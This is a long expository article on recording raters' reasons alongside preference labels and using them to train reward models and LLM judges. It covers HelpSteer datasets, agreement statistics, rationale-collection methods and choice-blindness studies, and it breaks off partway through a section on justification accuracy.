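# Collecting raters' reasons alongside their labels, and using them to train evaluators and role-playing agents

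## What a rationale is and what a label leaves out

Developers of language models rely on people, called *raters* (many papers say "annotators"), to judge what the models write. A rater's recorded verdict is a *label*, which can be a score, a category, or a choice between two responses. Much of the training data for chatbots consists of *preference pairs*, each with two responses to one prompt and a label for which is better. A *rationale* is the rater's reason for the label, and it can be a typed sentence, a spoken remark, a highlighted passage, or a ticked box. Most projects have kept only the label.

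*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical procedure. Three to five raters read a prompt and two responses, and each picked a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, which forced raters to look for small differences. The researchers averaged the three scores closest to one another and rounded the result, so each pair of responses ended up with a single whole number. The raters also had to explain their scores in writing, which is less typical.

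### Four votes for one reply

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. Reply A is 250 words long, opens kindly, and correctly warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of these drugs. Reply B is 60 words long, rather curt, and wrongly says there is no interaction. Four raters all prefer reply A, two because reply B is inaccurate, one because reply A has a warmer tone, and one because a longer answer looks more thorough. The dataset records the 4 to 0 vote but not these reasons.

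Accuracy, tone and length are *factors*, properties of an item that can sway its label. Reply A beats reply B on all three, so any of them could explain the label equally well. A model that learned "longer is better" from this pair would still label the pair correctly. Its mistake would show only on pairs where the factors favor different replies, for instance when a long, friendly answer is the dangerous one.

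The unanimous vote is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the long, warm reply had been the wrong one, the same four raters, judging for the same reasons, would have split two to two.

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) calls this difficulty the credit-assignment problem. Many features of an item could be responsible for its label, and the learning algorithm has to work out which ones were. More data can help, since other pairs will contain short correct answers and long wrong ones. But that takes a lot of labels, and it fails if the more accurate answer is also the longer one throughout the dataset.

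Raters do agree on labels for different reasons. The best evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a rater reads one sentence (the premise) and decides whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) is true, false, or could be either. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected at least ten labels with written reasons for each of 122 items. In 16 items, some raters chose the same label for very different reasons. In one of these, the premise has a speaker complaining of being sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is that the speaker is sick of summer. Two raters marked the hypothesis false, one because the speaker was talking about winter, and the other because a person who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer.

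*LiTEx* (2025) takes up this *within-label variation*, in which raters agree on the label but explain it differently, and sorts the explanations into eight types. A follow-up, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), applied these types to two datasets, following four raters in each. When all four gave the same label, any two of their explanations were of the same type 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. The sorting seems reliable, since a second person who repeated it on a sample mostly agreed. The percentages probably don't carry over to chatbot replies, which have many more properties to like or dislike than the sentence pairs in these datasets. If anything, that leaves more room for raters to choose the same label for different reasons.

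### How a label becomes a training signal

Human raters can't judge each of the millions of responses a chatbot produces during training. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, which scores or ranks responses, and use its scores in place of fresh human labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to it.

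The common kind of reward model is scalar: it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred response gets the higher number. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, Wang and colleagues give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

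Here $r$ is the model's score, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the chosen response scores one point higher, $\sigma$ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss rises to 1.31, and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order.

The formula has no term for the rater's reason. A reward model that awards one point per hundred words would give reply A 2.5 points and reply B 0.6, a gap of 1.9, for a small loss of 0.14. A reward model that scored the replies on the accuracy of their pharmacology and produced the same gap would have the same loss. Wang and colleagues also tried two versions of the formula that use more of the label, namely how strongly the raters preferred one response, but neither version uses the rationale.

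Other automated evaluators produce text. An *LLM judge* is a language model that developers prompt or train to give labels in place of a rater. In a common set-up, the judge writes a detailed comparison of two responses and then states which is better. A *generative reward model* works in much the same way, but developers use it to train other models. It writes a *critique*, which describes the strengths and faults of a response, before giving its verdict. Readers can compare this text point by point with the rationales that human raters wrote, which they can't do with a bare score such as 2.5.

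Training a model that writes before it decides usually involves reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model answers the same question several times (64 times in that work). Each answer receives a reward, and the method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

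$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, while $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in the group. The result $A_i$, the *advantage*, is positive for answers with above-average reward and negative for the others. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two other terms in the full objective keep each update small and the model close to its starting version. An older method, PPO, needed a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. GRPO is still in use, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula for rewards of 1 (right) and 0 (wrong).

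Suppose a generative reward model writes four critiques of the ibuprofen pair. In three it picks reply A, as the raters did, and gets a reward of 1. In the fourth it picks reply B and gets 0. Each critique's advantage is its reward minus the mean (0.75), divided by the standard deviation (0.43), which is about 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. If the model had picked reply A all four times, every advantage would have been zero and it would have learned nothing from the pair.

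A reward of this kind is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the verdict matches the human label. Of the three successful critiques, one might have caught the medical error and another might have praised the word count, but both get 0.58. A *process reward* depends on the quality of the reasoning behind the verdict. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version of this, with a separate model scoring each step of a solution. Such scoring is feasible for mathematics because a step in a calculation is either correct or incorrect. For a preference between two replies, somebody first has to establish what counts as good reasoning, and human rationales are an obvious place to look.

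### Agreement beyond chance

Projects that collect labels usually report how well their raters agree. Raw percentages can mislead, because raters who both favour one answer will often coincide by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce. Say two raters judge 100 preference pairs, each of them picks the first response 80 times, and they agree on 76 pairs. By chance they would both pick the first response in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both pick the second in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. An agreement of 76% sounds respectable, yet these raters have covered only a quarter of the distance between luck and perfect agreement. Had each of them picked the first response half the time, the same 76% would give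 a kappa of 0.52.

For the seven-option scale in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between −3 and 3 far more than one between −1 and 1. The raw scores gave a moderate 0.489. Keeping only the three closest scores for each pair, and dropping the tenth of pairs where even those were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose scores averaged zero raised it to 0.878. They had a sensible reason to filter, since uncertain labels can add noise to training. But most of the rise comes from removing disagreement, and a reader who sees only the last figure would think the raters agreed far more than they did.

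Kappa can also measure agreement on reasons. Here Hong and colleagues found that raters who gave the same type of reason were very likely to give the same label, but those who gave the same label agreed less well on the type of reason. In that task, then, an analyst can infer labels from reasons better than reasons from labels.

### Disagreement that is not error

Averaging scores and discarding outliers makes sense if there is one right answer and some raters missed it. In 2022 the linguist Barbara Plank introduced the term *human label variation* for disagreement that reflects real differences in interpretation or values. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, apply the idea to preference data. They argue that raters may weigh accuracy, concision, empathy and tone differently without any of them being mistaken. They cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues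 of two preference datasets, in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were plain error. Yet the major public datasets either use one rater per item or merge several raters' judgments into one label.

A label alone cannot show why raters disagree. Two raters who split over the ibuprofen replies might value different things, or one of them might have misread the question. Written reasons can often show which. Jiang and colleagues found six responses, across three items, in which the explanation showed that the rater had misread the sentences. In 28 of their 122 items, raters had understood the text but taken it to raise different questions. For example, one hypothesis stated that a commentator had a very large following among pundits because of a stance on air strikes. Some raters judged whether the following was large, and others judged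 whether the stance had caused it.

Xu and colleagues concede that telling variation from error remains hard in practice, and that many settings need a single decision even when raters disagree. For such settings, they suggest following the courts, where judges issue one binding ruling by majority and record the dissenting opinions. The equivalent dataset would have one label per item, with the conflicting reasons stored beside it.

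### From highlighted phrases to preference data

Collecting reasons for machine learning goes back at least to Zaidan and colleagues, who asked raters to highlight the words and phrases in film reviews that would persuade someone to see a film or avoid it. They called these passages rationales. To teach a classifier which passages were evidence, they deleted a highlighted passage from a review and required the classifier to be less sure about the cut version than about the original. At the largest training size, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking the passages roughly doubled the time per review for most raters. The gain came from highlights that one of the researchers made in 1,800 reviews, so it shows what careful and motivated marking can achieve.

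Highlights show which words a rater focused on, but not how the rater interpreted them. This limitation was already visible in that study, where two raters marked overlapping words in the same reviews, one as grounds for a positive verdict and the other as grounds for a negative one. A sentence like "for all its flaws, the film works" can support either verdict.

Later projects asked raters to explain labels in their own words. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added free-text reasons to some 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Earlier work had shown that a model could guess many of the labels without reading the premise, because words such as "nobody" tend to appear in false hypotheses. When Camburu and colleagues gave a model only the hypothesis and checked 100 test items by hand, it got 66 labels right but only about 7 explanations. Shortcuts that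 let a model guess the label seldom let it explain the label correctly, which is a strong argument for having reasons in the data. One weakness of the dataset is that raters were given the labels, so they explained judgments they had not made. Jiang and colleagues built their smaller collection partly to avoid this, by having the same person choose the label and explain it.

In *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 65 datasets of human explanations and sorted them into highlights, free text, and structured explanations such as chains of facts. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) added machine-generated reasons to two existing preference datasets for language models. In October 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference* became, as far as its makers knew, the first open general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by people.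 Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has over 40,000 samples.

### What people do with rationales

Researchers collect rationales to understand judgements, to check them, and to train models on them. In the ibuprofen example, rationales are needed for understanding. An analyst who reads them can see that only two of the four votes concerned accuracy, and can decide whether a medical chatbot should learn from the other two.

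Checking became prominent once labelling moved to online marketplaces, where a project usually sees only the final label from an anonymous worker, as *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) observed. In that study, workers rated how relevant web pages were to a search and pasted in two or three sentences from each page as support. A second worker could then confirm or correct the rating. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) says this helps because checking a bare label takes as much work as doing the task again, whereas a short excerpt narrows down what the second worker has to read. The excerpt also gives a worker who disagrees with the official answer a way to show that it is wrong.

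Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish two ways to train on rationales. Rationales can give extra guidance to a model that only predicts labels, as in the film-review study, or serve as examples for a model that must explain its own predictions. A related use they add is judging a model's explanations against human reasons.

A rationale complete enough for one of these purposes may be too incomplete for another. Zaidan and colleagues told their raters not to go out of their way to mark everything, which was reasonable when a few strong passages were enough to guide a classifier. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that instructions for highlighting generally ask for enough evidence and seldom for all of it. If a model cites a sound reason that the rater noticed but didn't mark, that reason will count as an error when the model's rationale is compared with the rater's.

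## Choosing how and when to record a rater's reasons

A project team has to choose how raters will give their reasons before it starts collecting labels, because few raters could explain months later why they preferred one chatbot reply to another. The methods range from highlighting a phrase to commenting aloud on a replay of the session, and they differ considerably in how much effort they require from the rater and how much of the rater's reasoning they fail to capture.

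### Ways of recording a reason

The oldest way to record reasons in machine learning is to have raters mark passages. The rater highlights the words that support the label, as in the film-review study, or copies them into a box. On an image, the rater can draw around a region. Software can confirm that a pasted excerpt appears in the text. In the ibuprofen example, a rater could mark the sentence in which reply B denies any interaction. But raters can't mark something that is missing, so if reply B had just left out the warning, no passage in it would show the fault. Kutlu and colleagues ran into this problem with web pages that had nothing to do with the search. To show that a page was not the home page of a radio program, one worker pasted in promotional text for Adobe Flash Player. Others wrote "N/A".

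Free text, in which the rater types a sentence or a paragraph, can cover omissions, tone, and facts from outside the item. It usually takes longer than marking a phrase, and a rater in a hurry can easily write something that would fit any pair, such as "reply A is more helpful". Kutlu and colleagues cite an early crowdsourcing project by Omar Alonso, who made comments optional because requiring them had produced so much unhelpful text.

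Ticking factors on a list is quicker. The rater ticks whichever options apply, such as "contains incorrect information" or "contains repetitions", and an analyst can count the ticks without reading anything. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), for example, has two boxes per response, one for leaking sensitive information and one for missing relevant information. But a tick for incorrect information leaves the analyst to work out which statement was wrong, and raters can't record a reason that isn't on the list.

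In a live think-aloud, the rater talks while working and software records the speech. This can catch passing thoughts, such as a first preference that the rater later drops. However, talking while reading is distracting, and people often describe what they are doing without explaining why. *CLEARFAIRY* (Son, Kim et al., 2025) measured the second problem with 12 professional interface designers, who explained their decisions aloud as they worked on web pages. An explanation counted as strong if it gave a real cause, such as a fact about the situation, a rule of the trade, or a comparison with an alternative. In an ordinary think-aloud, 13.9% of decisions came with a strong explanation. When an AI assistant picked out weak explanations and asked short questions about them, the share rose to 83.2%, with no increase in mental demand. Raters with a long queue of chatbot replies may have less patience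 for follow-up questions than these designers, who were making things rather than judging them and had set out to share their expertise.

In a retrospective think-aloud, raters label the items undisturbed, then watch a replay of their session and comment on it. The 32 trained raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this. Questions asked during the replay can't influence the labels, which are already recorded. However, the method requires a second pass through the material, and raters who have forgotten their reasons may give plausible ones instead.

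Asking people for their reasons right after they act gives them less time to forget. In *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave Amazon shoppers a browser plug-in that had an 8% chance of asking why they had just done what they did. They collected 604 reasons for 28,904 logged actions, or about one for every 48. Random timing keeps the burden low, but a pop-up can interrupt someone's train of thought over a trivial decision and then miss a more important one.

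Interface logs require no extra work from the rater. Software records what the rater looked at, in what order, for how long, and whether they went back. Logs can show that a rater chose between two long replies in only four seconds. However, they contain no reasons, and a long pause over a paragraph could mean interest, confusion, or an interruption. When He and colleagues gave such logs to a model meant to imitate the rater, its accuracy often fell, whereas spoken reasons helped the most.

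### An experiment with pasted excerpts

McDonnell and colleagues give the most detailed figures on what it costs to collect reasons and how doing so affects the labels. Kutlu and colleagues later described the same experiment at greater length, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, rated how relevant 700 web pages were to particular searches. The scale had four points, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant", with no neutral option. One version of the task asked only for a rating, a second also asked for the excerpt that supported it, and a third had two stages, with a reviewer checking another worker's rating and excerpt. The researchers collected five judgments per page in each version, or 10,500 in total. They did not screen workers or use test questions.

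The correct answers came from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. Some of the pages had changed since TREC's assessors saw them, so one of the researchers rated 200 of them again without looking at the official answers. The two sets of ratings agreed on whether a page was relevant 95% of the time.

| Version | Agreement between workers (kappa) | Accuracy with one worker | Accuracy with five workers | Time per judgment |
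|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 0.61 | 65% | 86% | 27 seconds |
| Rating and excerpt | 0.79 | 80% | 92% | 29 seconds |
| Two-stage | 0.85 | 85% (one worker, one reviewer) | 96% (one worker, four reviewers) | 26 seconds for the reviewer |

The accuracy figures are for the yes-or-no question of whether a page is relevant. On a stricter three-level scale, a single worker's accuracy rose from 47% to 64% with excerpts.

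Accuracy rose by 15 points for single workers even though the researchers ignored the content of the excerpts. Presumably some workers had been clicking without reading much, and having to find two supporting sentences made that harder. The researchers acknowledge that pay may also have played a part. Every task paid five cents, so people who expected the excerpts to be slow could leave that version to more willing workers. The researchers did rule out the simpler explanation that the excerpt version had attracted more practiced workers. In the 43% of the data that they could analyze, experienced workers did about the same share of both versions, and both groups were more accurate with excerpts (78.5% against 63% for experienced workers, and 74.7% against 61.5% for the rest).

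The two extra seconds are also an average only for people who had completed at least 20 tasks. These were only 8% of the workers, although they did about half of the judgments, and even they took longer to reach their usual speed with excerpts than without. Still, excerpts added far less time than highlights did in the film-review study, perhaps because Zaidan and colleagues wanted several highlights per review, and McDonnell and colleagues wanted one short excerpt.

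Reviewing seems especially time-efficient. One excerpt and one review together take about 55 seconds of experienced workers' time and reach 85% accuracy, while five plain ratings take 135 seconds and reach 86%. The reviewers fixed 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones.

Kutlu and colleagues also tried discarding ratings whose excerpts had little text in common with anyone else's. This raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96% in one study but lowered accuracy in another. They also cite less favorable results from two other groups, both of which used free-text reasons. Chang and colleagues (2017) found that asking for justifications alone did not make image labels more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) got better labels by having workers justify and then reconsider their answers, but spending the same money on more labels without reasons would have worked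 better. A worker can write a vague sentence about an image after a glance but has to find a relevant excerpt on the page, so the benefit may depend on a form of rationale that is hard to fake.

A pilot for the experiment gave another argument for keeping reasons. The workers agreed with one another and with the researcher who checked them, but not with the official ratings for that set of pages. Those ratings had no reasons attached, and the researchers never found out what caused the disagreement. They switched to a different set of pages.

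### How HelpSteer3 collected its reasons

Much of the later work on training evaluators depends on HelpSteer3, a collection from the chip company NVIDIA. Its raters wrote two kinds of rationale about the same responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, describe the longer kind, a critique of each response, and their companion paper *HelpSteer3-Preference* covers the preferences and the short justifications that go with them. The guidelines list the rater's work in this order:

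1. Flag and skip any prompt the project can't use, such as one that contains private data or asks for medical, legal or financial advice.
2. Score each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and tick boxes for specific faults, such as missing information or a contradiction.
3. Choose a preference on the same scale as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, or mark both responses as invalid.
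4. Write 50 to 250 words on how helpful each response is, without mentioning the other one.
5. Explain the preference in 10 to 50 words.

Raters were supposed to skip medical advice, so they would have skipped the ibuprofen question at the first step. This matters to anyone who wants to train a medical evaluator on their rationales.

Three to five raters worked on each task. Of the 40,476 pairs in the preference set, 46% are general, 22% involve code, 20% are in languages other than English, and 12% concern science and mathematics. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science tasks, experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for the other languages. They wrote all critiques in English. They could look at both responses before finalizing either critique, which was meant to keep them from being too harsh about small faults. Critiques average 438 characters and justifications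 215.

The raters also had a detailed rulebook that ranked the grounds for a preference, with helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. Length could normally decide only between responses that tied on everything else, and in a complete tie raters were told to lean toward the shorter one. A rater who simply likes long answers was therefore told not to act on that preference, and had little incentive to admit it. The rules seem to have affected the justifications. Words about length or detail appear in 38% of the justifications for code, against 31% for general tasks, and the researchers think this is probably because raters were asked to check whether code had enough explanatory comments. These justifications are therefore good evidence of how people explain a judgment under a particular set of rules, but weaker evidence of what people care about when they haven't been given any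 rules.

After collection, the researchers filtered out outlying preference scores, as they had for the earlier dataset. They filtered the critiques in a similar way because the outliers they had inspected tended to be mistaken. They give the example of a response that four raters find perfectly helpful and a fifth only slightly helpful. Filtering is reasonable on average, but it removes the fifth rater's reasons along with the score, and that rater is sometimes the only one who noticed the error.

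### Asking before or after the label

Raters who must give a reason before choosing a label have to look for evidence first, whereas raters who explain afterwards may just defend a choice they have already made. HelpSteer3's guidelines have raters write both explanations after giving the scores and the preference, and each explanation must open with a set sentence that states the verdict.

Whether to ask for the reason before or after the label depends on what the label is for. If there is a correct answer, as with a drug interaction, it makes sense to ask for the reason before or with the label, since the extra care helps. If the label should reflect how ordinary users react, asking afterwards is safer. Users don't write a justification before deciding whether they like a reply, and a rater who has to may favor qualities that are easy to put into words.

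A project should record whether raters gave their reasons before or after their labels, because this information is easy to lose. *HelpSteer2-Preference* rearranged raters' justifications to train one experimental judge, putting the explanation first and the verdict last. That order suits a model meant to reason before reaching a verdict, but the raters wrote the text to justify a preference. Someone who saw only the training file could easily mistake it for the reasoning that led to the preference.

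### Open text or a fixed list

A fixed list of reasons works well when a project's designers already know which factors matter; otherwise, open text works well. Some workers in the relevance experiment asked for a comment box because they could not express what they meant with an excerpt. The researchers had deliberately omitted one because free text is hard to check automatically. A sensible compromise is to start with open text in a pilot, turn the common answers into a list, and keep a box for everything else. Kutlu and colleagues describe a project on Arabic web search that ended up with much the same design, in which assessors who found a page irrelevant picked a reason from a list or wrote their own if none fitted.

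A list of reasons can influence what raters look for, a risk that open text mostly avoids. A rater who had not thought about repetition may start to look for it after seeing a box labelled "repetition". This is useful if the aim is a thorough inspection, but it spoils any count of how often people care about repetition unprompted.

Open text still needs guidance on length. McDonnell and colleagues found that without it, workers pasted in too little text to be useful. Single keywords might have encouraged workers to call a page relevant whenever it contained the search term, and very long excerpts would have saved the reviewer little reading. After several trials, the researchers settled on two or three sentences. They also shortened their instructions, because detailed definitions had left workers frustrated and less confident. They note that even Google's very detailed guidelines for this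 kind of work include the phrase "use your judgment" 22 times.

Two HelpSteer datasets allow a rough comparison of length limits. Unlike HelpSteer3, HelpSteer2-Preference did not limit justifications to one or two sentences, and they averaged 483 characters, more than twice the length of those in HelpSteer3. Researchers searched both collections for words associated with each factor. Words about correctness appeared in 68% of the longer justifications and 49% of the shorter ones, and words about length or detail in 47% and 31%. The limit may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts and raters also changed and a keyword search misses reasons phrased in other words. Some of the lost text was probably filler, since the biggest relative drop was in words like "helpful" and "useful", from 39% to 17%. Even so, researchers who want to know every factor a rater considered should be wary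 of a 50-word cap.

### Separate points or a paragraph

A paragraph often mixes several reasons with general praise, which makes it hard to compare with another rater's paragraph or a model's critique. Raters can instead list *atomic reasons*, each making one separate, checkable point. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants short advertisements for something called "Tips", with a limit of 100 and the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The human reasons come down to four points: response A never mentions the name "Tips", uses hashtags, and exceeds the limit, and response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. The last point counts against B, which the raters preferred. A rater defending B in a short paragraph could easily omit that point, but a list lets the rater record it separately.

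There are two ways to get a list of separate reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 split the existing HelpSteer3 rationales into points, leaving out repeats and vague remarks, and judged the results faithful after checking 93 of them by hand. For a second set of 350 creative-writing samples, they had raters write separate points from the start. They argue that this adds no burden beyond organizing the reasons, but organizing takes effort too, and a project would do well to time its own raters before relying on this claim. Splitting the text later is less work for raters, but a model then decides what counts as a reason, without the rater there to correct it.

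Lists also lose information about how much each point mattered to the rater. A rater might write, "B is shorter, but that hardly matters because it is wrong." As a list, this becomes "B is shorter" and "B is wrong", which doesn't show that the first point hardly mattered. Asking raters to rank their points by importance would preserve some of this information.

Filtering can also remove useful examples. In the set from HelpSteer3, the researchers kept only examples with three to seven points, because much shorter or longer lists were often a sign of poor feedback. This rule would exclude a pair whose only listed reason was a dangerous medical error, even though that reason can be enough to judge the pair. In the creative-writing set, they removed every sample on which the three raters disagreed, which left 207 of the 350. That gives a cleaner test for models, but one would most expect thoughtful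 people to differ on creative writing.

### Reasons on every item or on a sample

Suppose a project has 10,000 preference pairs and a rater needs three minutes to label each one, for a total of 500 hours. If writing a reason takes two more minutes, collecting reasons for every pair adds 333 hours, and collecting them for a fifth of the pairs adds 67. With three raters per pair, these totals triple.

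The two minutes are an assumption that heavily affects the total. If giving reasons lengthened the work by only 7%, as excerpts did for the experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, collecting them on every pair would take 37 extra hours. If it doubled the time, as in the film-review study, it would take 500 extra hours. A pilot with a few dozen pairs would show which estimate is closer.

Raters could instead spend the 333 hours producing about 6,700 more labels. This may well be a better use of the time if researchers only want accurate labels, as it was for Drapeau and colleagues. The extra labels would not help researchers learn why people have the preferences they do.

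Collecting reasons for a random fifth of the pairs is enough for many purposes. With 2,000 reasons, an analyst can estimate the share that mention accuracy to within about two percentage points. But a rare factor that matters in 1% of pairs would turn up only about 20 times, too few to study closely or to train a model on. The project could then collect extra reasons where they are most informative, such as on pairs that raters disagree on or that involve safety. It should keep these separate from the random sample, since contested pairs aren't typical.

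Raters should probably label a pair before they find out whether it needs a reason. If they knew beforehand, they might label those pairs more carefully, and the sample would no longer represent the others. Waiting to tell them loses some of the extra care that requiring a reason can produce, but the project could recover part of that care by telling raters at the start that they may have to defend any label.

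### Whether raters may see a model's analysis

HelpSteer3's raters were allowed to check facts with a search engine but not to use language models, and the companies that hired them took steps to enforce the ban. A rationale copied from a chatbot contains no information about the rater. It would also undermine any later test of models against human reasons, because the models would be compared with text that a model wrote.

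A softer rule is to let raters see a model's analysis after they have answered. In *PrivacyAlign*, raters see it only after submitting their labels, preference and explanation, so their first answers are independent of the model. If raters may then revise their answers, the project should store both versions, because the difference shows how much the analysis swayed them.

Showing suggestions at the start is riskier. Kutlu and colleagues warn that poor suggestions could be worse than none, and that even good ones might lead raters to settle for weaker reasons than they would have found alone. Son and colleagues' assistant learned from a designer's earlier answers and proposed reasons for new decisions. Designers accepted 85% of the proposals, some after edits, and reported that the suggestions helped them recall deeper reasons. They may have, but a designer could also accept a reason just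 because it was convincing, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the reasons were the designers' own.

Seeing someone else's reasoning can help raters. The reviewers in the relevance experiment saw another worker's rating and excerpt before giving their own, and they corrected most of the errors. But that task had fairly settled answers. When two replies are both defensible, the same kind of influence could make raters seem to agree more than they do.

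## Whether stated reasons are the real ones, and whether asking changes the label

Suppose a rater in the ibuprofen example writes, "I chose reply A because reply B is wrong about the interaction." A pharmacist can confirm that reply B is wrong, but it is much harder to confirm that the error made the rater choose reply A. The rater might have liked reply A's friendly opening and noticed the error only when looking for something to write. The rater might also have chosen differently if nobody had asked for a reason. Psychologists have studied both problems since at least the 1970s, mostly using items such as stockings, photographs and jam, and a few recent experiments have used text written by language models.

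### What people miss when they explain a choice

In the classic case against trusting stated reasons, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On their account, a person explaining a choice infers a plausible cause from general beliefs about what influences people, much as an onlooker would.

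In one of their experiments, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by picked the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

People also give reasons that had no effect on their judgment. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it increased the impact. Students who saw the passage only afterwards predicted almost the same effect.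 This match is good evidence for the onlooker theory, because readers who could consult their own reactions should have judged the passage's effect more accurately than students who were guessing.

A third experiment is more like rating chatbot replies. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. His coldness led most of those who saw that version to find his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, but they said that these traits had made them like him less. Raters who score a reply for correctness and overall helpfulness on one form, as HelpSteer3's raters did, could make the same mistake. A warm tone might raise the correctness score, and the rater would then sincerely cite correctness as the reason for the helpfulness score.

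Nisbett and Wilson said they chose situations in which they expected people to explain their own behavior incorrectly. They added that this mostly failed, because they predicted the effects no better than their subjects reported them. Still, demonstrations chosen this way can't show how often ordinary explanations are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause. A glaring medical error in reply B meets both conditions, but few raters would notice or believe that the order of the replies had affected their choice.

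### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to show that a particular person's explanation is false, which the stockings experiment could not do because it compared groups. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

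Participants noticed at once in 46 of 354 such trials (13%). The total rises to at most 26% if we count everyone who said later that something had seemed wrong. Using pairs of very different faces did not change the rate, but giving participants unlimited time to choose raised it somewhat. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

Some of the explanations praised a feature that the chosen face lacked, so they must have been about the wrong face. Others must have been about the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face in the photograph was solemn. Three judges scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which trials were swapped, and found no difference between swapped and ordinary trials.

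Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, checked whether the judges might have missed something subtle. They analyzed 391 new explanations by computer, using word counts and a statistical comparison of meaning. They had encouraged some of the 80 participants to keep talking for up to a minute, which raised the average explanation from 20 words to 97. They still found very few differences between invented explanations and the others. An analyst is therefore unlikely to recognize an invented reason by its fluency or confidence.

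The effect extends beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

These experiments show that people can give a convincing explanation for something that never happened, but not that they do so when nobody has tricked them. Johansson and colleagues mention the "radical reading" that invention is the norm and truthful reporting the exception, but their results don't require it, because an accurate explanation can sound like an invented one.

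### The same test with chatbot replies

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with 50 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public preference dataset. After some choices, they saw a second page with one reply, presented as the one they had chosen, and were asked to justify choosing it. In four of the 20 pairs, it was the reply they had rejected.

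Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had preferred a reply that said Lucifer is called the "morning star" because of an association with Venus. The second page showed the other reply, which said Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu reports the result as 91% of swaps undetected, but what people wrote in those trials is more mixed than this suggests:

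| What the justification contained | Share of the 200 swapped trials |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen reply | 9% |
| Points that matched the reply really chosen | 34.5% |
| Points that matched the swapped reply | 21% |
| Only vague praise that would fit either reply | 35.5% |

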